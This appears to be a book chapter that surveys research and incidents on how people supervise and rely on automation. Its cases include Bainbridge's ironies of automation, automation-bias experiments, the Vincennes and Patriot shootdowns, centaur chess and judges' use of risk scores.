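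If a government wants to raise food prices without impoverishing city workers, economists and officials first suggest how prices, wages and subsidies affect one another. Analysts turn these suggestions into a mathematical model, fit it to data and run it under different policies. The economists and officials look at the results, reject what seems wrong and revise the model. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the conclusions.

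Ashby's economic machine would search by itself, whereas experts using Qian's method see the results of every round and so have many chances to reject a policy that meets its targets by imposing a curfew. But their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right, because experts can share a mistake and may defer to the most senior person. The experts leading the process also may not be the people who have to live on the wages.

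Researchers still draw on Qian's idea of metasynthesis. In *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, Wu and Or (2025) return to it as a stepping stone towards systems in which people work with AI agents. They count Qian, under the older spelling Tsien, among the pioneers of their field.

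## Why people fail to supervise automation, 1983–2003

The technicians that Roth and colleagues studied worked directly on the faulty equipment, whereas an operator in an automated chemical plant may have little to do for months except watch, and then have to take control within minutes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people do this badly and why better automation can make them worse at it.

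### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge began with designers who think operators are unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Designers also make mistakes, which cause trouble once the plant is running. They cannot automate everything, so operators are left with the tasks that designers did not know how to automate. Licklider had complained about these leftover tasks in 1960, and Bainbridge explained why they are so hard to do.

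An operator might spend ten years controlling a reactor's temperature by hand, then five watching a computer do it. If the temperature climbs and the computer can't hold it, she has to take over. When she was in practice, she could bring the temperature to a new level with a few small adjustments. Handling a fault takes more skill than normal operation, but she has lost some of hers. Her timing is off, so she overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots the other way. She also can't tell whether the fault or her own corrections are making the temperature swing.

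Her knowledge has faded as well, because people remember best what they use often. She also doesn't know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has to act before she can do this.

An operator who only watches can call a supervisor, but the supervisor may be equally out of practice. Studies of vigilance had also shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers often tried to keep operators attentive by making them log the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

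Even an attentive operator will struggle to check the computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it could weigh more factors than she could, and faster. She cannot repeat its calculations in time, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If her judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to check them either.

The loss of manual skill can take years to appear. The first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, but the next generation would never have had that practice. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Doing so presumably broke the rules, but it kept up the operators' skills.

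### Her remedies

Bainbridge thought the right remedy depended on how fast a failure develops and whether the process can safely stop. If stopping is cheap and simple, the machine should shut itself down. If a failure develops in seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, the machine must respond automatically. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

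An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so somebody or something has to stabilise it. Pilots can gain time by practising a few responses in a realistic simulator until they hardly need to think about them. To keep up other skills, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. But nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training also has to cover general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

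She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Suppose a tank has a slow leak and a controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open, and then the level suddenly drops. An alarm on the valve's unusual movement would have warned the operator hours earlier. If operators have to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use steps and a speed they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

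Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Help from a computer can also make performance worse. This happened in one study she cites, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit. That suggests giving help when people are overloaded, but an earlier study had found that people left most of the work to the computer when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

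Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment of her own, and some steps in its argument rest on plausible reasoning. Later writers have extended the argument beyond automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies it to procedures and training, which engineers often use to make people behave more predictably. It argues that few of these measures would work unless people kept adapting them to circumstances.

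### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways the use of automation goes wrong. One is *misuse*, which means relying on it too much. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for many hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not intervene. Another is *disuse*, which means neglecting automation that would help, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

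Disuse often starts with false alarms. Suppose an alarm detects every engine fire but also sounds falsely on only one flight in 10,000. If one flight in a million has a real fire, the alarm will sound about 101 times in a million flights, and about 100 of those alarms will be false. A pilot who has learned to doubt the alarm will nearly always be right. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

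Their third term, *abuse*, applies to designers and managers who automate a job without regard for how well people will then perform. People are left with whatever tasks the machine does not do, which was Bainbridge's complaint. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may result from a design or management decision made years earlier.

### Eighty students and an unreliable aid

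In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias, a form of misuse. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the set-up in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map.

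Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid gave a correct prompt for 88, no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid gave no prompt (out of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
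| Wrong prompts followed (out of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses when the aid was right (out of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall (out of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong prompts, although the correct reading was on the same screen. The aided group still did better overall. The aid gained them about 11.2 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost them about 6.2 on the 12 where it failed. That is a gain of 0.13 for each event it got right and a loss of 0.52 for each it got wrong. If students kept behaving the same way, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five.

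This calculation counts every event equally. In a real cockpit, a missed engine fire matters far more than a late radio call, so an aid could raise the score and still make the flight more dangerous.

The aid does not seem to have freed much of the students' attention. Those who had it did not steer measurably better than those without it, and they rated the task as equally difficult. These results weaken the possible defence that the students sensibly left the gauges to the aid so they could concentrate on steering.

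Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), pilots on simulated flights received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, though they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

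Skitka's group then tested some obvious remedies on 144 more students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce errors, although the "co-pilot" also had multiplication problems to solve and may have had little attention to spare. Telling students that they must verify each prompt did not reliably help, and neither did showing "Verify" on the screen. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid gave no prompt.

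Alberdi (2009) objects to calling such errors "over-reliance", because the word suggests a single cause and leads managers to treat training as the cure. Training did not reduce missed events, which supports this objection. A student who knows about the bias can check a prompt when it appears, but nothing prompts her to look for an event that the aid has missed.

### Aviation became safer anyway

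Flying became much safer in the decades when airlines automated it. Airbus's accident statistics divide passenger jets into four generations, and each more automated generation has had a lower fatal accident rate than the one before. Engines, weather forecasts, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period, so automation does not account for all of the improvement.

The evidence is clearer for some individual devices. In the mid-1970s, American regulators began requiring large airliners to carry an alarm that sounds when the aircraft is flying towards the ground. Crashes of working aircraft into hills and mountains then became much rarer. The alarm detects a rare event that people are bad at watching for, and the pilot stays in practice by continuing to fly.

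Automation can prevent many ordinary accidents while introducing a few strange ones. Bainbridge's ironies are therefore a poor argument for removing it from aircraft, but a better one for closely examining the failures that remain.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian military. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

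The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded what its sensors detected and which buttons the crew pressed. Investigators could therefore compare the crew's beliefs with the data in front of them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives this sequence:

| Time (GMT) | Airliner's distance from ship | Events |
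|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles | Radar detects the airliner at 900 feet |
| 06:50 | about 40 | An operator identifies it as an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | The captain gets permission to fire at 20 miles if it ignores warnings |
| 06:52 | 20 | The captain holds fire; the airliner climbs past 10,000 feet |
| 06:53 | 15–16 | Another ship sends a last warning; soon afterwards an officer's team reports a descent |
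| 06:54:05 | about 9 | The captain turns the firing key; the airliner is above 13,000 feet |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | The missiles hit at 13,500 feet |

The first mistake was about the radio codes that aircraft send to identify themselves. The airliner sent only a civilian code, but an operator briefly picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had pointed his equipment at the airport and would have had to adjust it by hand to follow the airliner. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, thinks the signal most likely came from an F-14 on the ground. A sailor checked the airline timetable but found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable involved two time zones and the flight was 27 minutes late.

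Then the sailor coordinating the tactical information began reporting that the aircraft was descending by 1,000 feet per mile and speeding up. His own display would have shown it climbing. The captain was busy with the gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had made the ship lean heavily. The large screen in front of him could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. The officer advising him on air defence had the altitude on his own console but did not check it. That officer said of the people making the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them".

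Medical experts suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which somebody who is certain that a fighter is attacking may unconsciously reject information that doesn't fit. Cox explains at least one report differently. The captain asked about the aircraft using a tracking number that the system had reassigned from the airliner to an American jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. The answer the captain got accurately described that jet, which was descending.

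If Cox is right, the way Aegis handled tracking numbers contributed to the error, and stress is only part of the explanation. But Aegis recorded the airliner's altitude correctly throughout. The mistaken belief that the plane was descending persisted after the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first announced that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

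The captain had known of the possible threat for about four minutes, and once the aircraft was within about ten miles he had less than a minute to make the final decision. His superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crowe thought it probably hadn't decided the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report "may have been pivotal". Both concluded that the captain had acted reasonably given what he knew.

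Cox notes that other officers were less forgiving. The *Vincennes* had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders, so its captain had helped create the emergency that left him so little time. The commander of the nearby frigate *Sides* had correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner, but he kept this to himself because he assumed that the more advanced *Vincennes* had better information.

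That assumption is the closest the case comes to automation bias. The crew of the *Vincennes* were not following a machine's recommendation when they fired, and identifying the aircraft was their job. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. More automation of that kind might have prevented the attack.

### The Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army used the Patriot missile system to defend its troops against missiles and aircraft. Its computer classified whatever the radar detected. The crew could keep the decision to fire or set the system to fire automatically. The automatic setting put them on the loop, at about level 6 on the scale of ten.

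On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading for the battery. The Tornado's identification equipment did not respond, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, blamed a combination of causes. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery was still waiting for its own communications equipment, so it could not easily compare its picture with anyone else's. The crew had completed their training, but it had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given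 them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the computer had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby as a safeguard. When an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, the system fired, though by his account nobody had decided to fire at that moment.

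In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published a summary of its review of the Patriot's performance. The task force found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that the air defence systems did not share information well enough. It also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack. But in this war Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

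Those numbers create the same problem as the engine-fire alarm. If the computer misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missiles it reported would be friendly aircraft. The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

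### What each crew lacked

The captain of the *Vincennes* had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and had already used it by holding fire at 20 miles. He lacked epistemic access because the correct altitude was on other people's consoles and he heard a wrong one. Stress and lack of time also weakened his team's self-control, especially their attention.

The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire too, but they lacked epistemic access for a different reason. The computer had misclassified the plane, and they had little else to check its classification against. Their training also made them less willing to doubt it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that this kind of bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control a system. In the F/A-18 case, the people involved controlled the mode and the launchers,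 but once they made the launchers ready, they had no separate decision about whether to fire.

Telling every crew to trust the machine less would therefore be bad advice. Doubting the label on their console might have stopped the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado, but the passengers on Flight 655 might have lived if the officers had trusted the altitude on their consoles over what people around them were saying. A large arrow showing whether each aircraft was climbing could have helped the captain of the *Vincennes*, but it would not have helped the Patriot crew recognise the object coming towards them as a British plane on its way home.

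## People and computers playing chess together, 1997–2026

Chess offers an unusually clear record of what a person adds to a computer, and of how that changed as computers improved. Nobody disputes who won a game, and players can take hours or even months to judge a computer's analysis, whereas the crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had minutes at most to judge what their machines showed them.

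### Kasparov's proposal and the match in León

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. Eight years earlier he had easily beaten its predecessor, Deep Thought, as Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) recall in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*.

Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person examines a handful of moves, using experience to choose them. Kasparov wondered how well somebody could play by combining the two abilities. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay in The New York Review of Books, he described a partnership in which the computer would check calculations and catch blunders so the player could concentrate on strategy.

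Kasparov tried "Advanced Chess" against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had a computer with a chess program, or *engine*, and a database of past games. According to The Independent (1998), he led 2½–1½ after four games, but the match ended 3–3. He then won a five-minute play-off in which neither man had time to use his computer. The newspaper's report on the play-off suggested that a world champion who needs a computer to help him think should consider retiring.

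A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. He thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation, because Topalov now had the same help. That is plausible, but ten games are too few to establish it. No engine played alone, so the match also could not show whether a player with an engine was better than the engine by itself.

In 1999 Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format. Players now had to decide when to consult the computer as well as what to play. Rediff reported that in the fifth game Karpov used his computer much less than Anand did, yet still fell to less than a minute on his clock and had no time to consult it. Anand had over twenty minutes more and used his engine to work out an attack.

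### Two amateurs and three computers

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any kind of help, including engines, books and grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), 48 entrants played in a qualifier, and the best of them joined titled players and leading computer teams in an eight-round main event. Each side had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move. Eight teams then advanced to four-game knockout matches, with $10,000 for the winner.

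Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware, was the favourite. Its owners sponsored the tournament and entered two versions. The 16-processor version played without human help and scored 3½ out of 8, while the 32-processor version had human help and scored 4. The team using the 32-processor version had installed it two days before and had not fully tested it. Neither version reached the quarter-finals. An unknown entrant, ZackS, scored 6½.

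In the PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament, six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. The only engine playing alone at that stage ran on a server that examined about five million positions a second, and it lost to a grandmaster with a weaker machine. ChessBase concluded in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

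Four days later ZackS won the final, 2½–1½, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a strong colleague. ZackS turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three ordinary computers, one of which belonged to Cramton's father. Some people suspected that Kasparov had secretly helped them. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that Kasparov denied it and joked that the rules would probably have allowed help from the devil.

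Cramton's rating was 1685 and Stephen's was about 1400. ChessBase put some of their opponents 1,000 points higher. By the standard formula, a player with a disadvantage of that size can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.003

points per game, or about one point in 300 games. The amateurs' unaided chess therefore can't explain the win.

### What the winners did

The two men explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually began with three or fewer candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from the engines' consensus. Each man analysed different lines on his own computer. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the results, mainly from the engines Shredder and Fritz.

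Stephen and Cramton had also learned how each of their engines evaluated certain kinds of position, and where it was likely to be wrong. Stephen said he had played over 10,000 engine games on Playchess. An engine of that time searched a limited number of moves ahead and could miss what came just after, a problem called the *horizon effect*. A person who suspected this could play a few moves further down the line and run the search again from there.

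The third game of the final, the only one that wasn't drawn, shows how the amateurs worked. They chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 16 he played an idea he had found in a recent correspondence game, in which players send each other moves over months. Until then, the position had been rated fine for Dobrov in opening books. The amateurs gained two minutes on the clock while following their preparation, and later used their spare time to explore plans.

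On move 23, nearly all the amateurs' engines recommended advancing a pawn. The amateurs moved the queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to move his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. Four moves later, Fritz still gave Dobrov a slight advantage. By move 34, almost any engine would have evaluated his position as lost.

The method also failed at times. In the quarter-final, they had to move before they could reach a clear conclusion about a complicated position, and nearly lost the game.

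### Kasparov's conclusion

Kasparov concluded in his essay that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

The final is weak evidence for this. If two equally good teams draw half their games, each has about a 36% chance of winning a four-game match outright. ZackS's score of 12½ out of 15 in the earlier qualifier and main event is stronger evidence. Cramton also reached the final of the eighth freestyle tournament under another name, so he was probably not just lucky.

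It is harder to show that process was the cause. Nobody measured the grandmasters' processes, and it would be circular to call them worse because the grandmasters lost. ZackS also had excellent opening preparation, which is as much chess knowledge as a way of working. Titled players filled six of the eight quarter-final places, which would be odd if process mattered far more than strength.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides better evidence. It compares the same players' results in three kinds of tournament: ordinary chess, "centaur" chess, in which people play with the help of engines, and engine chess, in which people select and tune engines that play for them. Some people were consistently more successful than others in the tournaments with engines, but this success was unrelated, or even negatively related,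 to their ability at ordinary chess.

This supports half of Kasparov's claim, that handling an engine well is a separate skill from playing chess well. It does not show that the best handlers did better than an engine alone, because some people might consistently outperform others just by interfering less.

### From twelve wins to none

People playing with computers kept an edge over computers playing alone for a few years. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone won the qualifier for the sixth freestyle tournament, which had 112 participants. But *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that it came only sixth in the final. The winners were Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, and his wife Iweta, an international master.

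Correspondence chess gives people much more time to contribute, and its international federation allows engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, the 32nd world correspondence champion, describes how he used to beat opponents who had engines. In one game, the engines of the day favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards looked further ahead, chose a different endgame and won.

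He thinks such chances largely disappeared when engines began to judge positions with neural networks. In the world final he made a four-step plan to lure an opponent's pawn forward, but after 37 moves the pawn was still two squares short of where he needed it. Forcing it forward one more square would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He tried another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

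| World correspondence final | Result |
|---|---|
| 5th | Hans Berliner won with 12 more wins than losses |
| 32nd | Edwards won with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error |
| 33rd | 126 draws and 10 wins, all 10 because a player died |

Ten people shared the 33rd title in August 2025, because each had drawn every game except the one against the player who died. Tani (2025) writes in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the next final started with only 15 players because he could not find 17 qualified players who agreed to take part. Nickel (2025) writes in *Not all draws are the same* that around 98% of games in many tournaments are draws. The federation's server now hosts a trial of a scoring system that gives some draws more points than others.

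These draws show that human contributions now rarely decide a game, but they do not prove that people contribute nothing. Engines draw most of their games against equally good engines, and The Spectator Australia (2022) notes that organisers of a leading engine championship start games from unbalanced openings to avoid so many draws. If chess is a draw with correct play, as most experts believe, even a brilliant human idea may not win against an opponent who makes no serious mistake. To find out whether people still help, somebody would have to enter engines without human guidance in the same events and see whether they lose more often.

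### Choosing between two players

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) simulated the problem of choosing between a move recommended by a person and one recommended by a chess engine. Maia, a program trained to imitate people's moves at the level of a strong club player, took the person's place. Its partner was Leela, an engine that had learned entirely by playing itself. Whenever they disagreed, a third program, the manager, picked one of their two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine.

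| Maia and Leela at similar strength | Share of points won |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team with a strong engine as manager | 48–50% |
| Team with a manager trained on game results | 54% |
| Team with an "oracle" as manager | 80% |

Choosing at random gave a score between those of the two partners, as the coin toss did with the hundred scans. The strong engine would have scored 94% playing alone, but it was only a fair manager, probably because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. It might approve a sacrifice that only a superb player could follow up, even though Maia would then have to do so.

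The trained manager received the position but not the recommended moves, and learned which partner tended to do better in positions like it. A hospital manager might similarly learn which of two doctors to trust with which patients, without being able to diagnose anyone.

Both managers still improved on the better partner when Leela was somewhat stronger, but neither did in two teams whose partners were more unequal. The oracle still found large gains, which Shoresh and Loewenstein take as a sign that the weaker partner has a few very valuable moves to offer. But the oracle could simulate exactly how the opponent would reply. Some of its gain must come from this foreknowledge, which no real player has, so 80% is a poor guide to what a person and an engine could achieve.

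### Three different claims

People often cite freestyle chess as proof that humans and computers are better together. That claim can mean that the pair beats the person, that the pair beats the engine, or that the pair wins because of the person's choices.

A person playing with a computer is clearly stronger than a person playing alone. An amateur with a free chess engine on a phone would now beat any grandmaster who had no computer, even if the amateur only copied the engine's moves.

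Teams of people and engines probably did outplay engines alone in 2005, when several teams finished above Hydra and a grandmaster knocked out a faster machine. The comparison was imperfect, because the teams used different engines and computers. There is very little evidence that such teams have an advantage today. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 recent chess studies and found only seven that evaluated synergy between people and AI. They also point out that when an engine is strong enough, a person has few chances to improve its moves and many to make them worse. If an engine errs once in 100 moves, and a person overrides it four times and catches that one error, the person has corrected one move and probably worsened three.

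A pair's win over one engine does not show that the person's choices made the difference. ZackS had several engines, and a simple program that compared their answers might have captured some of the same benefit. Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager shows that a program can choose between partners well enough to beat both. A fair test in 2005 would have given such a program the amateurs' computers and opening files, but nobody ran that test.

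Licklider expected a period in which people and computers together would do better than either alone, and in chess it may have lasted only a decade or two. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that the human contribution not only shrank but also shifted from choosing moves towards choosing and tuning engines. A person can also learn from an engine and then play without it. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a study in which four elite grandmasters improved after studying ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Four people are a very small sample, but this use of a machine builds skill, which Bainbridge worried would fade.

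### Beyond the chessboard

Some of what ZackS did would work elsewhere. When two diagnostic programs disagree about a scan, a doctor has a reason to look harder, as the amateurs did when Shredder and Fritz disagreed. This check is less useful if both programs learned from the same data, because they may make the same mistake. A doctor can also learn where a program tends to fail by using it on thousands of old cases with known answers, and can set aside time for the cases where a second look might matter.

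This kind of practice depends on finding out who was right. Stephen could play an engine game in the evening and know the result that night. A doctor may wait five years to learn whether a treatment worked, and never learn what the alternative would have done. The rules of chess also stay the same, whereas a new drug or disease can make last year's experience misleading. People may remain useful for longer in work like this, because the machine also has less reliable feedback to learn from. But their own judgement has the same problem, so the machine's errors don't show that people's overrides are good. Mathematicians working with AI face a similar problem, though they can check a finished proof.

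Chess players also agree on the goal. Suppose a patient with throat cancer can choose between surgery, which offers a slightly better chance of survival but would take away her voice, and radiotherapy, which would probably preserve her voice. A program might predict both outcomes better than any doctor. If she is a singer, she may still choose radiotherapy, and that would not be the kind of mistake an engine finds in an amateur's moves.

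## Software in courts and public agencies, 2009–2025

A judge deciding whether to jail somebody before trial has to predict whether the person will miss court or commit a crime. The judge also has to decide how much risk justifies locking up somebody who may be innocent. Software can help with the prediction, and courts and public agencies have divided work between people and software in very different ways. Some judges receive a risk score that they may ignore. Some lawyers train a program to sort documents. For several years, Australia's welfare agency used a program to claim debts that no official had checked.

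### How a risk score adds up

According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), American jails hold nearly five million defendants a year who are legally presumed innocent. In many places, judges see a risk score when deciding whether to release them. Most scores come from simple checklists that add up points for facts about the defendant.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal record, but not race or gender, to score three risks. The first is missing a court date, and its points come from four facts:

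| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was already pending at the time of the alleged offence | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| A missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

Suppose a man has a pending charge, an old conviction and one missed court date last year. He gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which a fixed table converts to a score of 4 out of 6. The other two scores, for any new crime and for violent crime, work similarly. A local formula then combines all three scores with other information, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends release or cash bail.

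Anyone can check this sum by hand, but the checklist doesn't record why he missed court. If he was in hospital with a broken leg, the judge has a good reason to discount two of his four points, and Meehl would presumably have agreed.

### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without payment became the default for people with low or moderate scores, unless the judge gave a reason for departing from it. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2019), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare decisions before and after the change. She reported that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that missed court dates and crime before trial rose. Over time, judges returned to their earlier habits.

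The economist Albright also studied Kentucky, to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges there received recommendations in some cases and not in others. For defendants near the borderline, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that the judges' decisions changed even where the predictions had not. A likely reason is that a judge who releases somebody on official advice takes less of the blame if that person commits a crime.

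Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2002, hoping to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied 77,065 felony cases from the years around the change. They compared cases the score covered with cases it did not, before and after it was introduced. They also compared people who scored just above the cutoff for a lenient recommendation with people just below it, since the two groups were otherwise much alike.

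The score influenced judges. People just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be jailed or imprisoned than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But judges followed only 44% of the recommendations to keep somebody out of jail or prison, and they gave longer sentences to people with high scores. The total number of people locked up hardly changed. Reoffending did not fall, and may have risen by about one percentage point.

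The treatment of young people is part of the explanation. In Virginia's checklist, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous spells in prison or jail added only nine. Judges tend to think that a 20-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, so they were often lenient with young defendants despite their scores. A study that measures only reoffending would count these decisions as mistakes. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points for defendants under 23, relative to older ones. The actual relative increase was four points.

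But the judges also used their discretion unequally, and were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with others who had the same high score. Racial disparities did not measurably grow in the state as a whole, but they did grow in the courts that responded most to the score.

Virginia also had a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. Sentences for rape nevertheless became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, and several judges told them it did. Albright's results suggest a similar effect in Kentucky.

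The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), adds that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced the number of people incarcerated but lengthened young people's sentences. The score could not determine which outcome was preferable, so Virginia's lawmakers would have had to decide.

### A trial in Dane County

Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules for everyone at once, which makes it hard to rule out other causes. Dane County, Wisconsin, instead ran an experiment in which the court received the PSA for a randomly chosen half of eligible defendants for two and a half years (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The court commissioners who ran the defendants' first hearings could ignore it.

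Even in a randomised trial, when a commissioner demands cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if simply released. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Imai returned to the problem with Ben-Michael, Greiner and others in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), where they found a way to compare the two groups.

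Suppose there are 100 defendants in each group and commissioners release 75 of them. With the score, 63 of those released behave well and 12 do not. Without it, 61 behave well and 14 do not, which means two more mistaken releases. Because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Whatever that number is, the commissioners without the score must also have demanded bail from two more of these people, making four extra mistakes in all.

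The real difference was much smaller. In interim data on 1,891 cases, showing the score did not significantly change the rate of mistakes:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Commissioner demanded cash bail | 25% | 26% |

The commissioners agreed with the program a little more often when they could see its advice, but they demanded bail about as often with the advice as without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the PSA, deciding alone, would have made more mistakes than the commissioners about missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by demanding bail from people who would have behaved well. They present these figures to illustrate their method, not as the trial's final results.

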